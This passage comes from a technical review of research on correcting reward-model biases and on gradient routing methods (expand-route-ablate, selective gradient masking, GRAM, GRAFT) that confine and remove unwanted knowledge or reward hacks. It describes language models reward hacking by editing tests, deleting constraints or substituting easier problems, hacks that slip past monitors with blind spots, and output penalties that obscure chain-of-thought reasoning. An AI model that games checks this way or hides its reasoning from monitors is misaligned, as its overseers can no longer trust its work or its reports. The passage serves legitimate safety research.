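This reduced three biases, which Fein and colleagues call low-complexity: length, hedging and an answer's position in a list. The position result was the weakest, with significant improvement in only three of the five models. Removing all three together lowered average accuracy on a standard reward-model test from 70.1% to 69.3%.

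They class two other biases as high-complexity: a preference for the writing styles of particular language models, and sycophancy, or agreement with the user. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm. The models evidently used overlapping signals for agreement with right and wrong suggestions.

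Removal could also do harm when the bias was simpler. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of stated confidence each reward model preferred and the correctness of its choices. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the same directions had also carried accurate information.

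Their test of proxy pressure was mild. They used the corrected reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question, but didn't train a policy against it. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Where the pressure goes next

With a linear reward head, deleting a direction is the same thing as a penalty. If the head computes w·h, then after the deletion it computes

w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

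This has the form R − cM, with the probe's reading p·h as the monitor's score and w·p as the penalty weight. Discarding ODIN's length head likewise subtracts N from Q + N. ODIN's advantage over a length penalty is therefore best read as the advantage of a better-fitted correction, not as evidence that a policy behaves better when a behaviour is confined to one part of it. The policy still optimises the rest of the proxy, including any flaws nobody looked for.

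In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that penalising length can do harm. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting a multiple of answer length from the reward. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both had stayed at their original levels. A plausible reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already prefer answers that sound confident.

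Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can't tell from scores on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the tester knows the true reward. To find out, the developer has to use the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measure several biases in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out a replacement. They also re-examined one length correction, which had cut the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, three of the four best reward models had become more biased on a chat benchmark, now in favour of short answers.

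Small biases that remain after correction can matter a great deal under optimisation. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a frozen model whose scores depended partly on length. As the correction for length increased from none to full, the policy's answers changed in length by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. Full correction therefore changed length about as much as no correction did, but in the opposite direction. The increase wasn't necessarily harmful, since the fully corrected run also had the best score on a mathematics competition (29.2, against 21.2 before training).

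### Separate models for reasoning and output

The remaining design divides the policy. Developers may leave a model's chain of thought unpenalised so that a monitor can still learn something from it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues found that a penalty on the final output can reach the reasoning anyway. Write c for the reasoning, o for the output, R for the task reward and P for the output penalty. An ordinary policy-gradient update is

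(R − P)·[∇log π(c) + ∇log π(o | c)]

P multiplies the reasoning term too, so training reinforces reasoning that tends to precede harmless-looking outputs. Both terms also change the same weights, so a model that learns to make its outputs look harmless may start to make its reasoning look harmless.

Using one model for the reasoning and another for the output deals with the shared weights. It doesn't stop the penalty from influencing which reasoning gets reinforced. For that, the developer has to apply the penalty to the output alone:

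- reasoning: R·∇log π(c)
- output: (R − P)·∇log π(o | c)

Drori and colleagues tested both remedies under proxy pressure by penalising outputs during reinforcement learning. They report a better trade-off between readable reasoning and task performance than with ordinary training.

This confines the effect of the penalty, but the misbehaviour can still be in either model. If R rewards a hack that the output monitor misses, training reinforces the hack in both models. However, the reasoning may still reveal it to a second monitor, as long as nobody trains against that monitor's verdict. The developer can't delete either model, because the system needs both to answer. Removing the hack would require it to be learned by a part that the deployed system doesn't need.

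## Routing data to removable parameters in pre-training

Gradient routing is meant to confine what a network learns from unwanted material to a part that can be removed before deployment. In pre-training, the unwanted material is text on some subject, and the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that text. These experiments can test whether deletion removes what the network learned, and whether what it learned from unlabelled examples is also in the deleted part. They can't test how a localised behaviour responds to a faulty proxy, because pre-training has no reward to exploit.

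### Expand, route, ablate

*Gradient Routing* introduced a three-step procedure and tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The unwanted subject was woodland, and stories containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals made up 20% of the training data.

1. Expand: the researchers added 64 new neurons to the MLP block in each of the first five layers.
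2. Route: they trained the whole model from scratch to predict the next token. On certain tokens in the woodland stories, they reduced or reversed what the original neurons in those layers learned, while the new neurons learned as usual.
3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons, then trained the model very briefly on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

The more common a token was in woodland stories relative to other stories, the more strongly they routed it. "Tree" appeared only in woodland stories, so they multiplied its gradient in the original neurons by −0.75, which trained those neurons not to predict it. "The" is common everywhere, so they left its gradient unchanged. For "bird", they mixed 58.5% ordinary training with 41.5% full routing, which gives a multiplier of 0.585 − 0.415 × 0.75, or about 0.27.

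In preliminary measurements, the ablated model did worse than a model that had never seen the woodland stories on the unrouted tokens in those stories, but better on the routed ones. This is evidence against the possibility that the negative multiplier had merely taught the remaining network to avoid the word "tree" while it still knew plenty about woodland. If it had, the extra errors should have fallen mainly on the routed tokens. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model that the researchers had expanded but trained without routing made almost no difference.

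Still, the ablated model behaved differently from a model trained without the woodland stories. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model trained without those stories wrote fluently about a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread, while the ablated model wrote broken sentences. Even in a story about a kind girl, the ablated model left out a noun, writing that the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy".

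### When some labels are missing

To imitate an imperfect classifier, the researchers hid the labels of a random share of the woodland stories and treated those stories as ordinary ones. They compared expand, route, ablate with three alternatives:

- Filtering discards the labelled woodland stories and trains a new model on the rest.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a finished model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random vector, while other text produces the same activations as before.
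- DEMix, the design with separate expert layers for each domain, sends labelled woodland stories through one set of MLPs and everything else through another. The researchers then deleted the woodland set.

Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on woodland stories more than any alternative, including filtering, and this remained true after recovery fine-tuning on 64 woodland stories. But routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. With complete labels, filtering resisted recovery best. Once the researchers adjusted for general damage, the routed model resisted recovery only about as well as RMU, which lost most of its effect.

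In DEMix, deleting the woodland experts made the model *better* at woodland stories unless every label was present. Those experts had trained only on labelled woodland stories, while the other experts had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled woodland stories. DEMix is the architecture mentioned earlier in which absorption failed, presumably because the woodland experts were inactive on unlabelled stories. In the routed model, the new neurons are active on every story. But the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the reversed gradients, so the comparison doesn't prove that inactivity was the reason.

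### Labels that cover only a few words

Stories with randomly hidden labels closely resemble the labelled ones, so absorbing them should be fairly easy. Absorption is harder when the labelling has a blind spot, because the missed examples differ systematically from the caught ones. Two other experiments in *Gradient Routing* are closer to that case because they route only particular words.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model while routing the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, the list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. The output words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Changing the value of this dimension while the model ran steered its writing towards California.

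Changing the number can therefore make the model write about California, but this doesn't show that deleting it would remove the model's knowledge of California. Place names also tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so some of the alignment might have appeared without absorption.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text. Finally, they retrained it for 20 steps on two virology passages and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The table shows how far each loss rose above its level before deletion.

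| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so a rise of 0.182 cuts that token's geometric mean probability by about 17%, and a rise of 0.032 cuts it by about 3%. The second row shows that the effect extended well beyond the routed words, as absorption predicts.

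The first column is less encouraging, because deletion initially harmed general text more than virology. Virology came out worse only after the repair, which used general text and would probably favour it in any damaged model. The gap in the last column may therefore overstate how much virology knowledge the deleted neurons held. Two passages are also too few for a strong test of recovery.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

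Shilov and colleagues attributed some of the damage to the way the original method blocks gradients. Besides cutting off earlier layers, masking a layer's activations leaves the weights that carry results out of the block free to learn from routed text. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the retained parameters to zero. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer as removable parameters, and divided the training text into three groups:

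| Training text | Removable parameters while the model reads it | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Removable parameters only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both sets |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Off | Retained parameters only |

The last row works like an anchor update in GRAFT, since it trains the configuration that the developer will deploy.

In their first test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, a model trained with the labelled Spanish filtered out still clearly learned some Spanish. Selective gradient masking removed Spanish almost as well as perfect filtering, but the resulting model's English was only about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

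To measure how much the retained parameters learned from the unlabelled text, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match the ablated model's loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens needed in ordinary training ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run

In one run, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation its Spanish was no better than that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. Filtering always has 100% leakage by this definition, because the filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish as it would from any other text.

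Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is promising, but Spanish has much vocabulary that English lacks, so the two languages should be unusually easy to separate. The leakage measure may also make the method look better than it is, because deletion can make some tokens extremely improbable, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere by training an adjustment to each token's score after deletion, but they calculated leakage from uncorrected losses.

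### Where unlabelled examples send their updates

Absorption predicts that unlabelled Spanish should mostly update the removable parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a bilingual model that they had trained with perfect labels. They gave it new examples with no masking and measured the size of the gradient for each set of parameters, relative to the size of the parameters themselves:

relative update = |∇θ| ÷ |θ|

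Spanish examples produced larger relative updates in the removable parameters than in the retained ones, and English examples did the reverse. Dividing by |θ| favours the removable set, which is much smaller, but that can't explain the English result, so the removable parameters had evidently specialised in Spanish.

The retained parameters had specialised far less, and their updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than their updates from English. Inoculation predicts that unlabelled examples barely affect the retained parameters, so the Spanish updates should have been much smaller. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter more than its size, since a large update need not teach the model any Spanish. They did not measure direction, so the low leakage is stronger evidence for their method than the gradients. The gradients also come from a finished model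 that had never trained on unlabelled Spanish. They show that the conditions for absorption existed by the end of training, but not how early those conditions arose.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment better reflects real labelling errors. An existing classifier gave each article a single topic, so much biology remained in articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment. Shilov and colleagues compared their 254-million-parameter routed model with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed the three neighbouring subjects.

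The results are expressed as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model trained on all the articles would reach the same loss with 38% less computing power. A good method has a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
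| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge (a negative penalty) because they were trained with the same computing power on fewer subjects. Routing removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed military topics instead.

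However, most of the missing biology was never stored in the removable parameters. The routed model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before deletion, apparently because it learned the subject poorly when updating just one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. This may not matter to a developer who only wants the biology gone, but it makes the final figure of 99% weaker evidence of localisation than it first appears.

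Shilov and colleagues also tried a version with more removable neurons and looser masking. It learned biology much better, with a penalty of 30% before deletion, but the penalty after deletion was 88%, so more biology remained than with either filter. This trade-off could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, because removable parameters that learn a hack poorly can't satisfy the reward in the model's place or absorb related hacks.

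In the recovery fine-tuning described earlier, the routed model took seven times as many steps to relearn biology as a model treated with RMU, but only about as many as the filtered models.

The routed model's weaker general knowledge might have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about equal to the routed model's. The routed model's biology knowledge improved faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same course. Some of the knowledge was apparently easy to restore, but most of it was not.

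A less strict variant masks only the first of the two weight matrices in each MLP block. Shilov and colleagues describe it as closely resembling memorisation sinks, a 2025 method for isolating text that a model has memorised. The variant harmed general knowledge less than full masking did, but for a given level of general performance it removed less biology knowledge than either filter. This suggests that a broad subject will leak into the retained parameters through any weights left unmasked. It is only weak evidence about how well memorisation sinks work on individual memorised passages, their original purpose.

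### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They wanted a developer to be able to serve a model with its virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and the same model without it to everyone else. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each sensitive subject alongside the main one in every layer. The layer's output is

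h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on, unlike in DEMix, so the modules don't each have to learn English from scratch.

The training rules depend on the label of the batch. These are the settings for the 800-million-parameter model:

- On a virology batch, the main MLP and the virology module are on. The module always learns from the batch, while the rest of the network learns from it only half the time.
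- On a general batch, the main MLP is on and learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.

GRAM therefore deliberately lets labelled virology text update the retained parameters. Roland and colleagues examined the tradeoff in experiments with a 26-million-parameter story model. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached a given loss at step 6,000, a model with that loss would score 0.6.

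When labelled batches never updated the main network, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When labelled batches always updated it, the scores were 0.97 and 0.89, and recovery fine-tuning restored the score on removed topics to 0.97. Both models had the same modules, so providing a module for a topic was not enough to make the topic removable. The developer also had to keep the topic's gradients out of the rest of the network.

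A second set of runs showed why the deployed configuration needs its own training. When a module was on for every general batch, the main network came to rely on the modules. With all of them deleted, it scored only 0.79 on general stories, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings.

The next table compares GRAM with other methods on four story topics. Branched LoRA trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

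| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after recovery fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branched LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A model can learn from general stories most of what it needs to predict any story, so a score of 0.77 on a removed topic doesn't show that removal failed. Filtering is the fairer benchmark, and GRAM matched it. DEMix's low scores on removed topics don't show that removal worked, since it did almost as badly on everything else.

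### Real subjects, missing labels and larger models

Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language which represented a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, but it needed one training run instead of five. The modules increased the MLP parameters the developer has to store by 40%, although each one added only 10% to the parameters in use.

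Recovery fine-tuning used about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, repeated up to 200 times. It undid most of MaxEnt's forgetting and much less of GRAM's. Branched LoRA resisted recovery about as well as GRAM, as expected, because its frozen base was never trained on the labelled text. When the labels are complete, routing therefore has no clear advantage in removal over adding the sensitive subjects later. However, GRAM worked better than Branched LoRA when several modules were on at once.

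The methods differed much more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels in a 400-million-parameter version. For GRAM, they kept every module on for unlabelled batches so that the whole network learned from them. The other methods had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and branched LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

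This is the best evidence for absorption in pre-training, but it is indirect, because Roland and colleagues offer absorption as the likely explanation and have not tested it. They also had to shrink each module from 10% of the main MLP to 1.25% to get good performance, so the result may depend on careful tuning. The scores were measured before any retraining, and the missing labels were again spread across all the text instead of concentrated in particular kinds of text.

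GRAM's results remained close to those of filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, larger models had relatively less knowledge of the removed subjects, and that knowledge was harder to recover. The added difficulty is partly due to the test itself, because the recovery data stayed at about 500,000 tokens while the original training data for each sensitive subject grew with the model. The recovery data equalled about a fifth of the subject's training data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients between small batches.

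### What recovery fine-tuning says about proxy pressure

Recovery fine-tuning trains the network on correct examples of the removed material after the removable parameters are gone, and each step makes those examples more likely. A faulty reward, by contrast, can only reinforce text the model itself produces, and in gradient routing it does so while the removable parameters are still there.

Recovery is the harsher test in that it can teach a model things it would never have written by itself, but it is milder in that the tester chooses the examples and stops after a fixed amount of training.

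Passing a recovery test is still useful evidence about later reinforcement learning, because training has less to reinforce if little of a behaviour remains. A hack that the model writes once in a million answers would probably never appear in a coding run of the length Wong and colleagues used. But the pre-training studies measured how well models predict text, which doesn't show how often a model would produce a particular behaviour.

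Biology is also slow to relearn because it consists of many facts. But a hack may take only a few lines of code, so even a model that has never hacked might learn to do it quickly by using skills the developer wants to keep.

In a small image experiment, *Gradient Routing* trained a network to compress and reconstruct only the handwritten digits 5 to 9. A second network could learn to use the compressed codes to reconstruct the digits 0 to 4, which the first network had never seen, as accurately as 5 to 9. The average error was 0.08 for both groups. Routing separated the two groups, raising the error on 0 to 4 to 0.32, but only with an added penalty that kept the codes sparse.

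The reverse inference is even weaker. A model might finish reinforcement learning without hacking because the removable parameters produced the rewarded behaviour in place of the retained ones. The retained parameters could still contain nearly everything needed to hack, in which case recovery fine-tuning would succeed quickly.

The supply of unlabelled examples also differs between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The bilingual model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens regardless of what it learned from them. In reinforcement learning, if the retained parameters learn an unflagged hack, the next batch may contain more examples of it. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training with human feedback as unknown, and say it could reinforce or erode the separation between modules.

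## Reinforcement learning experiments that compare routing with penalties

Two groups of experiments have compared routing with a direct penalty by training a policy on a reward it can exploit. The first, in 2024, used a small agent on a grid. The second, in 2026, used language models with up to 8 billion parameters and is the most direct test so far of whether routing works better than a penalty when the monitor has a blind spot.

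### Diamonds and ghosts

The gridworld in *Gradient Routing* is the earlier example of a task where no reward based on the supervisor's information could work. Each episode starts with an agent, a diamond and a ghost on random squares of a 5×5 grid, and ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 steps. The true return is 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, with the same discount per step as before.

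Each of the two squares is independently under oversight with probability p, and the agent can see which ones are. When p is 5%, neither square is under oversight in about 90% of episodes (0.95²).

The researchers compared three ways of using these incomplete labels:

- Naive training is a direct penalty. The agent gets −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for any other arrival, including those the supervisor can't identify.
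- Filtering discards every episode that ends on a square without oversight, and rewards the rest correctly.
- Routing gives the same reward for an observed ghost as for an observed diamond, and uses the label to choose which part of the network learns.

The routed network contains two experts, which are small networks that each read the whole grid, and a gate that outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1. The network combines the experts' outputs as

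Γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) × (ghost expert)

and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the four possible moves. When the supervisor sees the agent reach a ghost, the ghost expert learns from the episode, the diamond expert doesn't, and an extra loss term pushes Γ towards 0. An observed diamond does the reverse. Episodes without a label update both experts and the gate in the ordinary way. After training, the researchers fix Γ at 1, which removes the ghost expert from every decision.

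After training for 328 million steps in the grid, the naive agent had learned nearly the best behaviour for its reward. It avoided ghosts under oversight but walked to an unobserved ghost whenever one was closer than the diamond.

Filtering failed for a different reason. The agent's choices help determine which episodes pass the filter, so the remaining episodes aren't a random sample. For example, if neither square is under oversight, the only episodes left are those in which the agent reached neither. Below 40% oversight, the agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

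At low oversight, the routed agent did better than both. It achieved a worthwhile return with only 1% oversight, and with 5% it did as well as the other methods did with about 30%. If anything, this comparison favours the other methods, because the researchers tested each agent at the oversight level it had trained with. At 30%, at least one square is under oversight in about half of the test episodes. Most of the naive agent's improvement at higher levels came from the larger share of episodes with oversight, not from better behaviour in episodes without it.

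The researchers also trained an agent with an "oracle" filter, which no real supervisor could use. This agent learned from a random sample of episodes, all correctly labelled. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many training steps to reach the routed agent's performance, but its average return eventually exceeded the routed agent's by about 0.2.

The routed agent fell short because it almost never headed for a ghost but would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. This is unsurprising, since training had never penalised it for reaching a ghost. *Gradient Routing* connects the problem to a general risk of deleting a disposition, or tendency to act in a certain way. The rest of the network takes over situations that the deleted part used to handle, and may never have learned to handle them well. Further training could fix this, but if it used the original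 faulty reward, it could also bring the disposition back.

Localisation was fragile even though the network had only 273,000 parameters and its two experts matched the two goals exactly. When the researchers kept routing but fixed the gate at an equal mixture, the experts specialised early in training and then, on average, lost their specialisation. Using a learned gate without routing didn't produce reliable specialisation either.

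### GRAFT, step by step

Ward and colleagues dispensed with the gate when they adapted routing to language models. In GRAFT, both adapters contribute to every answer during ordinary training, and each layer's MLP output becomes

original block(x) + retained adapter(x) + removable adapter(x)

The last weight matrix in each adapter starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer and 28.3 million parameters. The two adapters together are about 0.7% of the size of the base model.

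Training then repeats these steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt from the target environment, which has the faulty reward.
2. With only the retained adapter on, it writes answers to prompts from the anchor environment.
3. The monitor flags some of the target answers. Their rewards stay the same.
4. The training program calculates each answer's advantage.
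5. Unflagged target answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the removable adapter, with double weight, and anchor answers update only the retained one.

For target answers, the advantage in step 4 is

(reward − mean reward of the group's unflagged answers) ÷ standard deviation of all the group's rewards

If the monitor flags an entire group, the program subtracts the mean of the whole group instead. Anchor answers get ordinary GRPO advantages. The loss is then a sum with one term per answer, so the program can send each answer's gradient to a different place.

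The doubling depends on the change to Adam described earlier. If the monitor flagged every answer, doubling would raise a removable weight's typical gradient from, say, 1 to 2. Ordinary Adam would then divide by 2 and cancel the doubling, whereas GRAFT would still divide by 1.

After the last step, the developer deletes the removable adapter. GRAFT's anchor updates address the problem found in the gridworld, because they have already trained the retained adapter to work alone. The procedure takes about as much compute as ordinary training with adapters of the same total size, if the code handles the separate gradients efficiently.

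### Three ways to cheat at arithmetic

The main reinforcement learning experiment trained Qwen3-8B in the environment from *Countdown-Code*. Each prompt gives the model some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19, 35 and 98, and asks for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. Here the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns two files, one containing the problem and its expression, and the other containing a test. It gets the reward if the solution it returns passes the test it returns, so it can cheat by editing either file:

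- Trivial test: it replaces the test with one that always passes.
- Constraint removal: it deletes the check on which numbers the expression uses. It could then answer the example above with "98".
- Problem substitution: it changes the problem to an easier one. For example, it could change the target to 28 and answer 44 + 19 − 35.

Ward and colleagues used a monitor that catches every trivial test but misses the other two hacks. They measured task performance separately, on a version of the problems with no files to edit, so the model could score only by solving them.

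They also primed the model to hack before reinforcement learning, following the method in *Countdown-Code*. That study collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but when they were first fine-tuned on this data, Qwen3-8B and most of the other models of similar size also learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

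In Ward and colleagues' version, the primed model hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Trivial tests made up 2.0 percentage points of this, constraint removal 1.6 and problem substitution 0.8. A batch of 1,024 answers would therefore contain about 16 cases of constraint removal that training could reinforce.

Without any intervention, the model came to use trivial tests in most of its answers. Two of three runs collapsed, and their performance on the clean problems fell far below where it started. A direct penalty eliminated trivial tests, but constraint removal rose to about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula R − cM predicts.

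With GRAFT, the full model used trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the removable adapter, the model used hacks of any type in 1.6% of its answers. It solved 79.2% of the clean problems, compared with 60.2% for the primed model before reinforcement learning. They report an average gain of roughly 16 points, but these figures imply 19. The best of the other methods solved about as many problems, so GRAFT's main advantage was its lower hack rate.

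The deployed model hacked less than the model it started from. This may be partly because the priming data taught it to cheat on problems it couldn't solve, and there were now fewer such problems.

Neither of the two training differences that could have favoured GRAFT seems to explain the result. GRAFT's learning rate was about a third of that in the penalty runs, because Ward and colleagues tuned each method separately. But a control without routing still hacked in about 22% of answers at GRAFT's learning rate. GRAFT also trained on 64 honest anchor answers for every 1,024 target answers. Without them, its hack rate was 0.4% and its solve rate was 77.8%, which Ward and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rates with them.

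A more important limitation is that the full model rarely produced hacks the monitor misses, so GRAFT had few to divert into the removable adapter. The result is consistent with preempted exploration, but it doesn't show whether deleting the adapter would have eliminated constraint removal if the model had learned it. The experiment also had no filtering baseline, which would have helped show how much the removable adapter contributed.

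The monitor also happened to cover the hack that this kind of priming encourages. In *Countdown-Code*, a primed 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test, while an unprimed 3-billion-parameter model cheated by changing the target. If the monitor had caught only changed targets, it would have missed the primed model's main hack, which would then have updated both adapters from the start. The arrangement therefore favours routing, although it isn't unrealistic, because developers probably tend to build monitors for the hacks they see most often.

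### Which model would a developer choose?

A developer in this situation would see the proxy reward and the flagged hacks, but not the true hack rate. Ward and colleagues imitated the developer's choice by scoring the trained models as

proxy reward − 2 × flagged hack rate

Leaving GRAFT out, the model with the highest score was one trained with the penalty. It hacked in 28% of its answers.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this happens. It assumes that every honest solution and every hack passes the returned test, and that everything else fails.

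| Model | Honest solutions | Flagged hacks | Unflagged hacks | Proxy reward | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 78% | 0% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hacks in the blind spot | 65% | 0% | 28% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hacks openly | 25% | 70% | 0% | 0.95 | −0.45 |

The score correctly rules out the model that hacks openly. Of the other two, the one that hacks more scores higher, because each unflagged hack counts as a solved problem. A larger penalty on flagged hacks wouldn't change this, since neither model has any.

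The same difficulty applies to choosing between GRAFT and a penalty. If a developer trained one model with each and kept the one with the better score, the penalised model could win because it had discovered constraint removal, which is a reason to reject it. GRAFT protects a developer only if the developer commits to it for reasons other than the score or has a better way of testing the finished models. Tuning the learning rate on visible results carries the same risk, since a setting that helps a penalised model discover constraint removal would look like an improvement.

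### The same models on other coding problems

Ward and colleagues also tested the Countdown-trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They presented the problems in a similar two-file format and again let the models edit the tests. The table gives average results in percent. Each hack rate is the sum of the rates that Ward and colleagues report for separate types of hack.

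| Model | HumanEval solved | HumanEval hacks | LeetCode solved | LeetCode hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| No intervention | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
| Penalty | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 67.0 | 8.7 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Anchor problems only | 75.1 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

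On both sets, the penalised model hacked more than it had before reinforcement learning, while deleting GRAFT's removable adapter brought hacking back to about the original level. The LeetCode comparison favours GRAFT, because its anchor problems came from LeetCode and the penalised model hadn't trained on any. The last row shows how much such training can help by itself. HumanEval is a fairer comparison, and the two methods solved a similar share of its problems, given the large variation between the penalty runs.

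The LeetCode results also provide some evidence that the removable adapter learned something broader than the trick the monitor flagged. Before the adapter was deleted, the GRAFT model's most common hack was to write the expected answers of the visible tests directly into its code. It did this on 30.8% of the problems, compared with 8.8% before reinforcement learning, and deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 7.6%. The model couldn't have practised this hack in Countdown, where each prompt is a single problem with no hidden tests.

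This broader tendency depended heavily on the prompt format, though. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that looked less like the training prompts. The extra hacking persisted with only one, which showed the model the tests but didn't let it edit them. With the other four, the full model hacked about as often as the original, so deletion only reduced task performance, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

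### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, in six simpler environments to get a wider range of blind spots. The last column gives the hack rate before training and, in brackets, the part due to forms of hacking that the monitor misses.

| Task | Hack that earns extra reward | Form the monitor misses | Initial hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
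| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% (0.2%) |
| Add two three-digit numbers | Adding intensifiers such as "indeed" | Intensifiers other than "indeed" | 14.7% (2.8%) |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between the entries | 4.7% (3.3%) |
| Answer questions about household objects | Adding intensifiers | "Indeed" without the others | 8.0% (6.4%) |
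| Say which country a city is in | Adding intensifiers | Intensifiers other than "indeed" | 3.7% (1.5%) |
| Answer questions about objects for a boss or a student | Adding flattering words | Flattery without the word "beautiful" | 3.0% (2.0%) |

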